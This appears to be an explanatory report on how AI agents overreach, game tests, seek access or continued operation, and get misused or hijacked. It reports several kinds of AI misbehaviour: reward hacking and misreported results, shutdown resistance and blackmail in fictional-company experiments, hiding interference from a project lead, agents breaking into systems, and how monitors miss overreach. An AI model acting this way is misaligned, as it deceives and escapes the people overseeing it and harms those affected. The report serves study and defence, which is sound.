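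Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers to the researchers' questions acknowledged that its actions might affect the real world. By the time it published the package, almost none did. Tools for interpreting the model's internal activity showed some signs of unspoken doubt, but Anthropic considers these signs inconclusive.

Another approach is to change the evidence and see whether the behaviour changes. When there were clearer signs of a real system just before the decision to publish, the model noted that the system might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. Yet it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

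Criminal law in many countries distinguishes knowledge from recklessness, which means being aware of a serious risk and taking it anyway. Recklessness describes Mythos 5 better, at least around the time it chose its plan. A sincere belief later in the run would be a weak excuse, because it came from the model's own slanted reading of the evidence. A model whose answers vary with the wording of the question may have no settled belief at all, but the replays avoid this problem because they show what information would have changed the outcome.

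Opus 4.7 was missing information about permission, and it hardly ever raised the question of whether it was allowed to enter a real system. In unmodified replays, it took some action against the real company about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record that showed the business was years old left the rate almost unchanged, at 67%, because the model already accepted that the company was real. A banner forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were harmless reading. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

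The research model's decision to stop is less reassuring because in replays it backed away within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But when Anthropic added a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, the model gave up in every replay that began when its target disappeared. The early Opus 4.6 had also tried to quit, so a working exit, which is an easy safeguard to add, could have prevented at least that incident.

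### How supervisors miss overreach

An automated monitor can miss overreach because it accepts the agent's reasons. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 record, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model kept reasoning that everything was simulated. When the monitor was given only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) conclude in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that developers aim for efficient oversight instead of perfect oversight. They interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers restricted agents before they started, planned the work with them, watched them as they ran and reviewed the results. The developers found agent-written code difficult to review, and one way they coped was to treat passing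 tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

Tests are a much weaker safeguard against overreach than against ordinary mistakes, such as a broken checkout page, which they will probably catch. A test of the checkout page will pass even if the agent also used a password it found elsewhere or deleted a folder that no test opens. A review at the end may reveal the deletion, but it may be too late to undo it.

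Watching the agent live helps only if the user can see what it is doing. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asked Claude Cowork, another of Anthropic's agents, to tidy a desktop. The user could not see which files it was removing until a folder of about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared.

Seventeen interviews cannot show how common these habits are. The participants were also skilled, heavy users of agents at well-resourced organisations, and Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced people to have more trouble. A reviewer looking for overreach would need a record of everything the agent had touched, including files and accounts unrelated to the request.

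## Satisfying the measure of success without doing the task

A coding agent asked to fix a bug can pass every test without fixing it. Suppose an online shop's checkout adds up prices wrongly and the tests try three baskets. The agent could correct the addition, or it could add a rule that returns the expected total for those three baskets and leaves every other customer with a wrong bill. Researchers call the second approach specification gaming or reward hacking, because the agent scores well on the stated measure of success without achieving its purpose.

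The best-known example is older than language-model agents. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program trained by reinforcement learning to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. The program instead circled in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way around the course, yet it scored on average about 20% higher than human players.

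Goal misgeneralisation can look similar but has a different cause. The measure is right, but the system has learned another goal that earned the same reward during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a game in which the player must reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the program often ignored the coin and ran to the end. It missed the reward by doing this, whereas the boat earned more by circling. Changing the points would have helped with the boat, but CoinRun's reward was already correct, so it needed more varied training levels instead.

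### When a proxy is hackable

Suppose an honest attempt at the checkout bug has a 40% chance of passing the tests, and writing special cases for the three baskets has a 95% chance. Assume too that an honest pass means a real repair and that special-casing never repairs anything. If the agent special-cases with probability *p*, then

chance of passing the tests = 0.40 + 0.55*p*

chance of a real repair = 0.40 × (1 − *p*)

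An agent that is always honest passes 40% of the time and repairs the bug just as often, while one that always special-cases passes 95% of the time but never repairs the bug. Training that rewards passes will therefore increase *p*.

This fits the definition in Joar Skalse and colleagues' *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). A proxy, here the test result, is a measure that stands in for what people want. It is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy score while lowering the true score.

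Skalse and colleagues proved that a proxy measure is hackable in all but two trivial cases if the agent can adopt any stochastic policy, meaning one that may choose its actions at random with set probabilities. In the first case, the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true measure does. In the second, one of the two measures gives every policy the same score.

The condition is so strict because agents can choose at random, and a proxy that ranks outcomes correctly can still have the wrong distances between them. For example, leaving the bug alone might be worth 0, a partial repair 1 and a full repair 10, while the proxy scores them 0, 9 and 10, which is the same order. An agent that makes a full repair half the time and otherwise does nothing averages 5 on both measures. If it always makes the partial repair instead, its proxy score rises to 9 and the true value falls to 1.

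The theorem shows only that a harmful change of policy exists. An agent may never find it, the loss may be tiny, and many other changes will raise both scores, as moving from no repair to a full repair does here. Skalse and colleagues also showed that non-trivial unhackable proxies exist when the agent chooses from a finite list of policies. Imperfect measures can therefore work well in practice, but a developer cannot assume that one will keep working as agents get better at searching for high scores.

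### Impossible tasks

If the agent lacks the access it needs to fix the bug, honest attempts never pass, while special-casing still passes 95% of the time. Every pass is then gamed, so training on passes rewards only gaming. By comparison, about 70% of passes are gamed when the bug is fixable and the agent divides its attempts equally between the two methods.

A reviewer can change this by catching gamed passes and scoring them zero. For the fixable bug, honesty scores higher on average once the reviewer catches more than 58% of gamed passes, because at that rate gaming averages 0.95 × 0.42, or about 0.40, the same as honesty. For the impossible bug, gaming scores higher at any catch rate below 100%, unless being caught loses points or an honest report of failure earns some. Anthropic rewarded honest reports of failure in its impossible training tasks.

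Experiments on unwinnable tasks have produced high rates of gaming. Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, told models to beat a chess engine far stronger than they were. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs and never won normally, as Ward (2026) recounts in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*. The older o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of its runs. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's evaluations, reports gaming rates on impossible coding problems of 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.5% for the later Claude Mythos Preview.

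### How often agents game ordinary tasks

The widest public comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) states that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

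| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Differences between models ranked next to each other mean little, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

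Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than specification gaming because it includes crossing a boundary as well as tampering with the scorer. In one case that Faisal describes, an agent had to free space in a shared build cache (a store of files that programmers reuse) and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The agent did free the space, so its fault was closer to overreach than to gaming. The share of pure gaming must therefore be somewhat lower than the table suggests.

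Gaming is just as widespread in security tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asks models to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated system while following set rules. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried to cheat in some runs, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the machine that ran the test. AISI treats the measured rates as lower bounds because the language model it used to review the runs may have missed some cases. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, which AISI attributes to differences in training.

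A configuration error made one AISI task impossible. The model kept trying to get around the error, to the point of running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own infrastructure, and set off a security alert.

Cheating can also make a model look much more capable than it is. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on 23 security tasks for the company Dreadnode. When they were not warned against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved the tasks legitimately only 26.1% of the time, a difference of about 15% of all runs. NIST, the US standards agency, had found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from the same benchmark, but it was analysing older data collected for other purposes and warns that its tool may have missed cases.

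All these figures depend on someone recognising the cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on human or AI judges by planting loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one. Agents may also find other loopholes.

### Fewer mentions, more shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor that reads it can sometimes spot a planned shortcut. Developers may also want to penalize such plans during training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The run was not part of any production model.

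Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of the solutions that tend to accompany hacks became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

The last two figures are shares of the shortcuts, not of all runs. If the 26% rise in telltale features reflects an equal rise in shortcuts, the number of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled, since 1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 is about 4.1. Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, and mentions stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, though it comes from one small run.

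The penalty was itself a hackable proxy. Google wanted the model to take fewer shortcuts, but training satisfied the penalty by making the model mention them less. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Even without such a penalty, however, the reasoning is not a complete record. AISI found that models often cheated without reasoning about it, and that some considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

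### From a wrong score to a real loss

Gaming a test does little damage until somebody relies on the result. If the agent falsely reports that the checkout is fixed, the shop puts the code live and its customers pay the wrong amounts. The shop may also stop looking for the bug, so a false report can be worse than an admitted failure.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is an unreliable way to find out. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, the models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat and described those attempts as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes five cases in which an agent took active steps that could have fooled its user even on closer review. No agent in METR's cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its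 logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them.

People already game measures at others' expense. In 2016 US regulators fined the bank Wells Fargo because employees had secretly opened accounts in customers' names to meet sales targets. An agent with a similar target could do similar damage faster. The loan agent from earlier, which has to keep expected losses under a limit, could do so by asking applicants to resubmit their details without the debts that raise their risk score. Estimated losses would fall while actual losses grew, and some applicants would get loans they could not repay. A hospital's agent could shorten a waiting list by removing patients who missed one call. A customer-service agent judged on how many complaints it closes could close those from people who were slow to reply.

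These three cases are hypothetical, and evidence from ordinary use is thin. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. A language model labelled 217 of them as reward hacking, 87 as faked metrics and 45 as tampering with tests, and one report can carry several labels. Nobody has verified the reports. Most of them concern other misbehaviour, and about four fifths of the whole collection involved either no real damage or a loss the user could recover from. Users can report only what they notice, so the collection leaves out cases where an agent gamed the measure and the user believed the task was done.

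Harmless gaming may also make harmful gaming more likely. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* found that, after models were trained on examples of gaming that did only minor harm, successful gaming on tasks where it would do serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which probably made the habit easier to transfer. Some agents have already done damage outside a test in pursuit of a score. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face to try to learn how their test was scored.

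### Whether better specifications would solve it

On one view, these failures are just bad specification. The designers of the boat race could have rewarded finishing, and the shop could test the checkout on baskets the agent has never seen. Such hidden tests work well against the checkout bug, because code written for three baskets will fail on almost any other.

Clearer instructions help too, but less. Kouremetis tried increasingly severe prompts, and the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. The harshest prompt listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Even then, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than they had without the warning. Agents also switched from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure. An instruction not to hack similarly backfired on impossible tasks that involved operating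 a computer, raising Opus 4.6's hacking rate from 24.0% to 31.6%, according to the notes in *Reward Hacking*.

What an agent is told about the measure also matters. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Many companies do accept work on that basis, so to avoid giving this instruction they would have to change their review process as well as the wording.

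Hidden tests also require someone who can recognize a right answer, which is easy for a shopping basket but much harder for a research report or nursing care. For this reason, AISI considers successful cheating especially dangerous in fields such as AI safety research. Delegating is worthwhile because the task doesn't have to be fully specified, and a specification detailed enough to rule out every shortcut would remove that benefit.

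Gray Swan's results suggest that the specification is only part of the cause. Every model faced the same scenarios, yet the rate of cheating ranged from under 1% to over 60%, and from 8.0% to 62.8% among Google's models alone. A company can therefore greatly reduce gaming by choosing a different model, without changing its instructions. It would still need hidden checks, because a model that rarely cheats in Gray Swan's scenarios may cheat more often under an untested target.

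## Seeking access, resources and continued operation as means to an end

Suppose the bank plans to take the loan agent offline at six for maintenance, and twenty applications are still open. Nobody asked the agent to care about staying on, but postponing the maintenance would help it clear the queue. Continued operation would then be an instrumental subgoal, something an agent seeks because it helps to reach another goal. Most such subgoals are harmless. When Claude asked to read the company's expense policy, it sought access as a means of filing receipts. The trouble starts when an agent takes what it should have asked for, or resists people who want to stop or change it. (Agents can also do serious damage without any such subgoal, as the Claude models did when they recklessly pursued an assigned exercise inside real companies' systems.)

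### From chess to self-protection

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies unless their designers counteracted them. His example in a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), was a robot built to play chess. A robot that someone has turned off plays no chess, so it would try to prevent that. He expected it also to copy itself to other machines, to take resources, and to protect its goal from alteration. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general idea instrumental convergence. The argument can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

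1. The agent has a goal that later events can advance or frustrate.
2. For most such goals, the agent is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, gains resources and access, and keeps the same goal.
3. A capable agent can recognise this.
4. It will act accordingly unless something else it values, or some outside control, stands in the way.
5. So agents with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same means.

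An AI system need not fear death to seek continued operation. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" for that reason, pointing out that people file their tax returns without a drive to do so. He adds that software that can easily copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy, as long as something with the same goal carries on.

The first premise requires some long-term planning and the fourth requires goal-directedness, two of the characteristics Chan and colleagues use to judge agency. The fourth is also the most disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that a means can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. He gives the example that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. The argument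 for catastrophe requires the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

Thorstad argues against that strongest claim, but most of the harms discussed here don't depend on it. An agent can delay its own shutdown by an hour, or spend another team's budget, without any plan to take power from humanity. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a similar middle position. It argues that power is a convergent means in several formal senses, some stronger than others, but doesn't defend the whole case for catastrophe.

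### Three times in four

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) stated the second premise mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They consider an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and ask what the best possible policy would do. They define a state as giving the agent more power if the agent can get more reward from there, averaged over many possible reward functions.

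Imagine an agent with two choices. If it accepts shutdown, it stays off for good. If it carries on, it can reach any of three outcomes and remain there. Only the long-run average reward counts, so whatever the agent earns on the way makes no difference. Now draw the rewards of the four final outcomes independently from one continuous distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so

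chance that shutdown is best = 1/4

chance that carrying on is best = 3/4

With 99 outcomes behind the second choice, the chance that carrying on is best rises to 99%, although no reward function mentions survival.

Four different rewards, say 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and only 6 of these give shutdown the 10. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this that does not depend on random draws. For any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour avoiding a given dead end as favour ending up in it. They apply the result to Pac-Man, where most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying at once, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

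Counting every rearrangement equally is a large assumption, because designers don't choose rewards at random. Suppose the other three rewards are still random numbers between 0 and 1, but the designers fix the reward for shutdown at 0.9. Shutdown is then best whenever the other three all fall below 0.9, which has a probability of 0.9³, or about 73%, up from 25% when all four rewards are random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but think it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

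Thorstad objects to using counts of states to predict an agent's behaviour. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has five states and the alternative leads to three, the best outcome lies in Dreamland five times in eight. Either designers can make agents safe by adding dream states, or a sophisticated agent would treat those states as much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour. This is a convincing reason not to read "three times in four" as a forecast. The objection is weaker against Omohundro's chess robot argument, which starts from a known goal and doesn't depend on counting states.

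Trained systems don't meet the theorem's conditions in other ways. The theorem covers optimal policies in fully observable environments, whereas a coding agent sees only a small part of a company's systems and often makes mistakes. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal but still expect their main conclusions to carry over. However, a language model in use does not normally search for the action with the highest reward. Its behavior comes from tendencies formed in training, and the theorem doesn't cover how those tendencies form.

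Training could also instil the tendency by rewarding the useful results that gaining power often brings. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that if people penalise the behaviour when they notice it, training could end up rewarding the cases they miss.

Other formal results are mixed. Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that even agents with randomly selected desires would be biased towards preserving those desires and towards choices that leave less to chance. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds some tendency to keep options open, but argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) concludes that such critiques change what experiments have to show but do not remove the safety concern.

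### Blackmail in a fictional company

Early experiments recorded only the text that models produced. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that language models, when asked, gave answers expressing a wish to avoid shutdown, but those models had no means of acting on their answers.

Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" gave 16 models access to a fictional company's email and let them act. From the emails, the models learned that they faced replacement or that the company's aims now conflicted with their own. Models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown, according to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026).

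In one version, the model's goal was to serve American interests, and the emails showed that Kyle, who was about to wipe the model, was having an affair. A typical blackmailing model reasoned that decommissioning "would permanently end that capability" and called the threat an ethical grey area, but still made it. This reasoning repeats the second premise almost word for word. The blackmail rate was 65% in an experimental Claude model that had not yet received the corrective training described below.

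Later attempts to repeat the result have mostly produced refusals. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran a blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage. The models clearly refused to leak files to a competitor. In the blackmail scenario they refused or hedged, and some answers hit the length limit before reaching a decision. This may be due to better training or to the fame of the original scenarios, and the paper calls for harder and less public ones.

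In one scenario from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself, and the project lead overrules the agent. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised action once. The other ten models never did so in 200 runs combined, though many of them blocked or altered the experiment and told the team.

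Deception in these runs was a means to an end. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, Gemini hid its change because it expected the team to reverse it if they knew, and it admitted the change when the project lead asked directly. An agent with no general tendency to lie can still deceive for this reason if honesty would obstruct its goal.

### Rates in more ordinary work

Two 2026 benchmarks use undramatic scenarios. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut. For example, an agent trying to keep a training run from being shut down to control costs could request an extension or tamper with the shutdown controls. A program checked the final state of the system, so the score did not depend on what the model wrote about its motives.

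The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. That total includes versions of the tasks in which the shortcut was permitted, so it does not measure disobedience alone. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the cases. They took the shortcut in about 17% of their runs, compared with about 2% for the other eight models. Blocking the approved procedure had the largest effect, raising the rate by 15.7 percentage points, or 33 extra cases in 210 runs. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

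*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of a Linux computer for 2,800 tasks. The researchers looked for actions beyond what a task required, such as an agent that creates a read-only account for an auditor and also gives itself unrestricted access. In some conditions, the instructions threatened the model with termination if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests. Language models judged the records, and the researchers corrected the results against human labels because the judges flagged too much. The corrected rate of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5%, depending on the model. The judges caught every case when models were explicitly prompted to seek power, so the low rates are unlikely to be due to judges missing such behavior.

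Azarm and colleagues saw more specification gaming and resistance to goal changes than power-seeking. They count resistance to goal changes as a separate problem, but Bostrom treats keeping one's goals as a convergent means, in a sense more basic than survival. By his definition, the benchmark's headline figure understates how much instrumental behaviour they found.

### Training that reduced the behaviour

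Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail came mainly from a gap in Claude's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. In their view, when the model had tools and was put in a dramatic situation, it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about disobedient machines. This is also a reason to doubt one piece of Thorstad's evidence, because a good answer in chat is a poor guide to what a model will do with tools. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligent computer curing cancer, it would give everyone tumours to speed up research, and it refused on moral grounds.

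The researchers then trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and averaged the results of three tests: blackmail, research sabotage, and framing someone for a crime. Training text is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Training material | Harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of refusals in similar scenarios | 15% |
| About the same amount, with ethical reasons for refusing | 3% |
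| 85 million tokens of the same kind | 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 1% |
| The same advice, without a final rewrite to fit Claude's constitution | 19% |

The advice training data hardly resembles the tests, since the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Yet the model trained on it also did better on a broader automated audit than the models trained on scenarios that closely resembled the tests. Separately, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

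The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the original evaluation. The score is weaker evidence of good behavior for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic had trained them on scenarios built to resemble the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had the broader training. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with small and medium-sized models and do not claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking. They also cannot rule out that Claude would still do harm in untested scenarios.

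### Contrived scenes, borrowed roles and suspected tests

Critics call the blackmail scenarios contrived, and they are too contrived to show how often such behavior occurs. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and adjusted their scenarios against particular models, so they warn against ranking models by the results. A model may have a low score only because nobody found the version of the scenario that would make it fail. The two benchmarks of ordinary work are better guides to frequency, and the rates on them are low.

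But elements of these scenarios also occur outside laboratories. The agent at PocketOS searched for a token because it needed one, and OpenAI's agents took credentials during the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Lynch and colleagues also recount a case of coercion, though a cruder one than blackmail over an affair. An agent running on OpenClaw had its code rejected by a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, and published a personal attack on him to coerce him into reversing the decision.

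A second doubt is that the models may only have been playing a part. Kutasov and colleagues' own results support this. Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to sabotage a rival's cancer research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, and fictional stories about better-behaved machines improved its behaviour. The Next Web replies that "the cost is the same" whether or not the AI is acting. That is true for the person threatened, but the cause matters a great deal for predicting or preventing the next case, because new stories might change a model that is imitating fiction without changing one that really needs access, resources or continued operation to reach its goal.

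Models may also behave differently because they notice that they are being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out that changing whether models thought they were under evaluation affected the results of the 2025 study. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, far more often than most other models. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to mean much. A model may also notice a test without mentioning it.

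A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better because it thinks someone is watching, which makes a low misbehaviour score less reassuring. Or it may behave worse because it thinks nothing is real, but that possibility is not very reassuring either, given that Claude has broken into real organisations.

### Telling a sought means from an imitated one

If an agent seeks something because it is useful, it should stop when the thing becomes useless. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues test this in their benchmark. Two versions of each task permit the shortcut, but it helps with the task in only one of them. An agent that takes the shortcut equally often in both is following a habit, like the small OpenAI model that kept picking up keys after researchers had removed the door.

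*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* tests for bias by swapping a model's role. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), the model judges a proposed software upgrade twice, once as the system in use and once as its possible replacement. If it invents drawbacks of switching only when it would be replaced, it is favouring itself. The test can detect this bias but can't show where it came from, since a model could have absorbed self-preservation from the same stories as blackmail.

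A clearer test would use a case where shutting down helps the agent reach its goal. Suppose the loan agent could clear its queue only if the bank restarted it. An agent that values staying on only as a means to its goal should accept the restart or even ask for it, while one that imitates fictional machines might still resist.

Shutdown experiments also need clear instructions. Existential Indifference reports that in Palisade Research's tests, models resisted shutdown in up to 97% of runs despite explicit orders not to interfere. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a later analysis that traced much of the resistance in such tests to ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to wording. A model that resists because it misinterprets the task as taking priority over the shutdown order has a different fault from one that values its own survival.

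Current evidence suggests that the blackmail was at least partly imitation, because it varied so much with the names and stories used. The shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices* look more like means chosen to reach a goal. They became much more common when the task required them, while dramatic wording, which should encourage role-playing, made little difference. But an agent may have kept trying until something worked, with no plan to gain power. Its written reasoning cannot show which explanation is right, since a model can copy an argument for self-preservation as easily as it can copy the act.

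A deployer can act on the shortcut results without knowing the cause. If the loan agent has a working way to ask for more time and cannot itself change the maintenance schedule, it has less reason to look for another way to get it and less chance of finding one.

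## Agents used or hijacked to do harm

An agent can overreach, game a test or resist shutdown without anyone intending harm, but people can also use agents to do harm deliberately. This is misuse when the person responsible is the agent's own user or operator, and hijacking when it is an outsider whose text the agent reads while working. The culprit may also be the supplier of a tainted component that the agent depends on, such as a plug-in or a software library.

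A fraudster could use an agent similar to the bank's to prepare hundreds of false loan applications. An applicant could hide a sentence in a payslip telling the bank's agent to approve the loan. The company that sells the bank its document-reading software could alter it to send customers' documents to the company's own server.

Agency makes each of these worse in a different way. A chatbot can advise the fraudster, but an agent does most of the work, so the fraud takes less skill and labour. The hidden sentence might distort a credit score, but a loan officer would still have to act on the score, whereas an agent that follows the sentence releases the money itself. A tainted document reader could feed the agent false instructions, which the agent might carry out with its other tools. The reader could then cause a payment even though it has no access to the payment system.

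### An espionage campaign run largely by an agent

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, though Beijing has denied involvement, according to The Express Tribune. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

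The operators chose the targets. Software they had built then split each attack into small technical jobs, none of which looked malicious on its own, and passed them to several instances of Claude. The operators also pretended to work for security firms testing clients' defences. Claude mapped the networks, looked for weaknesses, exploited them and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

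Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. But Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting credentials that did not work or "discoveries" that were already public. This slowed the operators down because they had to check its results.

The percentage doesn't include the work of building the software that directed Claude. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called building that software the hardest part of the system. He also estimated that the operation would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people.

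Some outside experts wanted more evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the techniques were all already widely available and that Anthropic had published no technical traces that defenders could look for. Klein replied that the company had shared those privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had sped up and how often people had to intervene. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would choose a closely monitored American model, and suggested that they wanted to be seen.

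These criticisms do little to weaken Anthropic's claim about labour, since nobody disputes that a few people directed a great deal of activity. The case gives less support to the company's claim that less experienced groups could now mount such attacks, because a well-resourced group had to build the software first.

A year later, attackers could get such software ready-made. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One framework, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both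 criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

### The AI Security Institute's network tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far models can get into simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, without human help. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended range where AISI had planted a route for models to find. AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run.

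| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Although there were few runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions is probably above 78%, because a model with that rate would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

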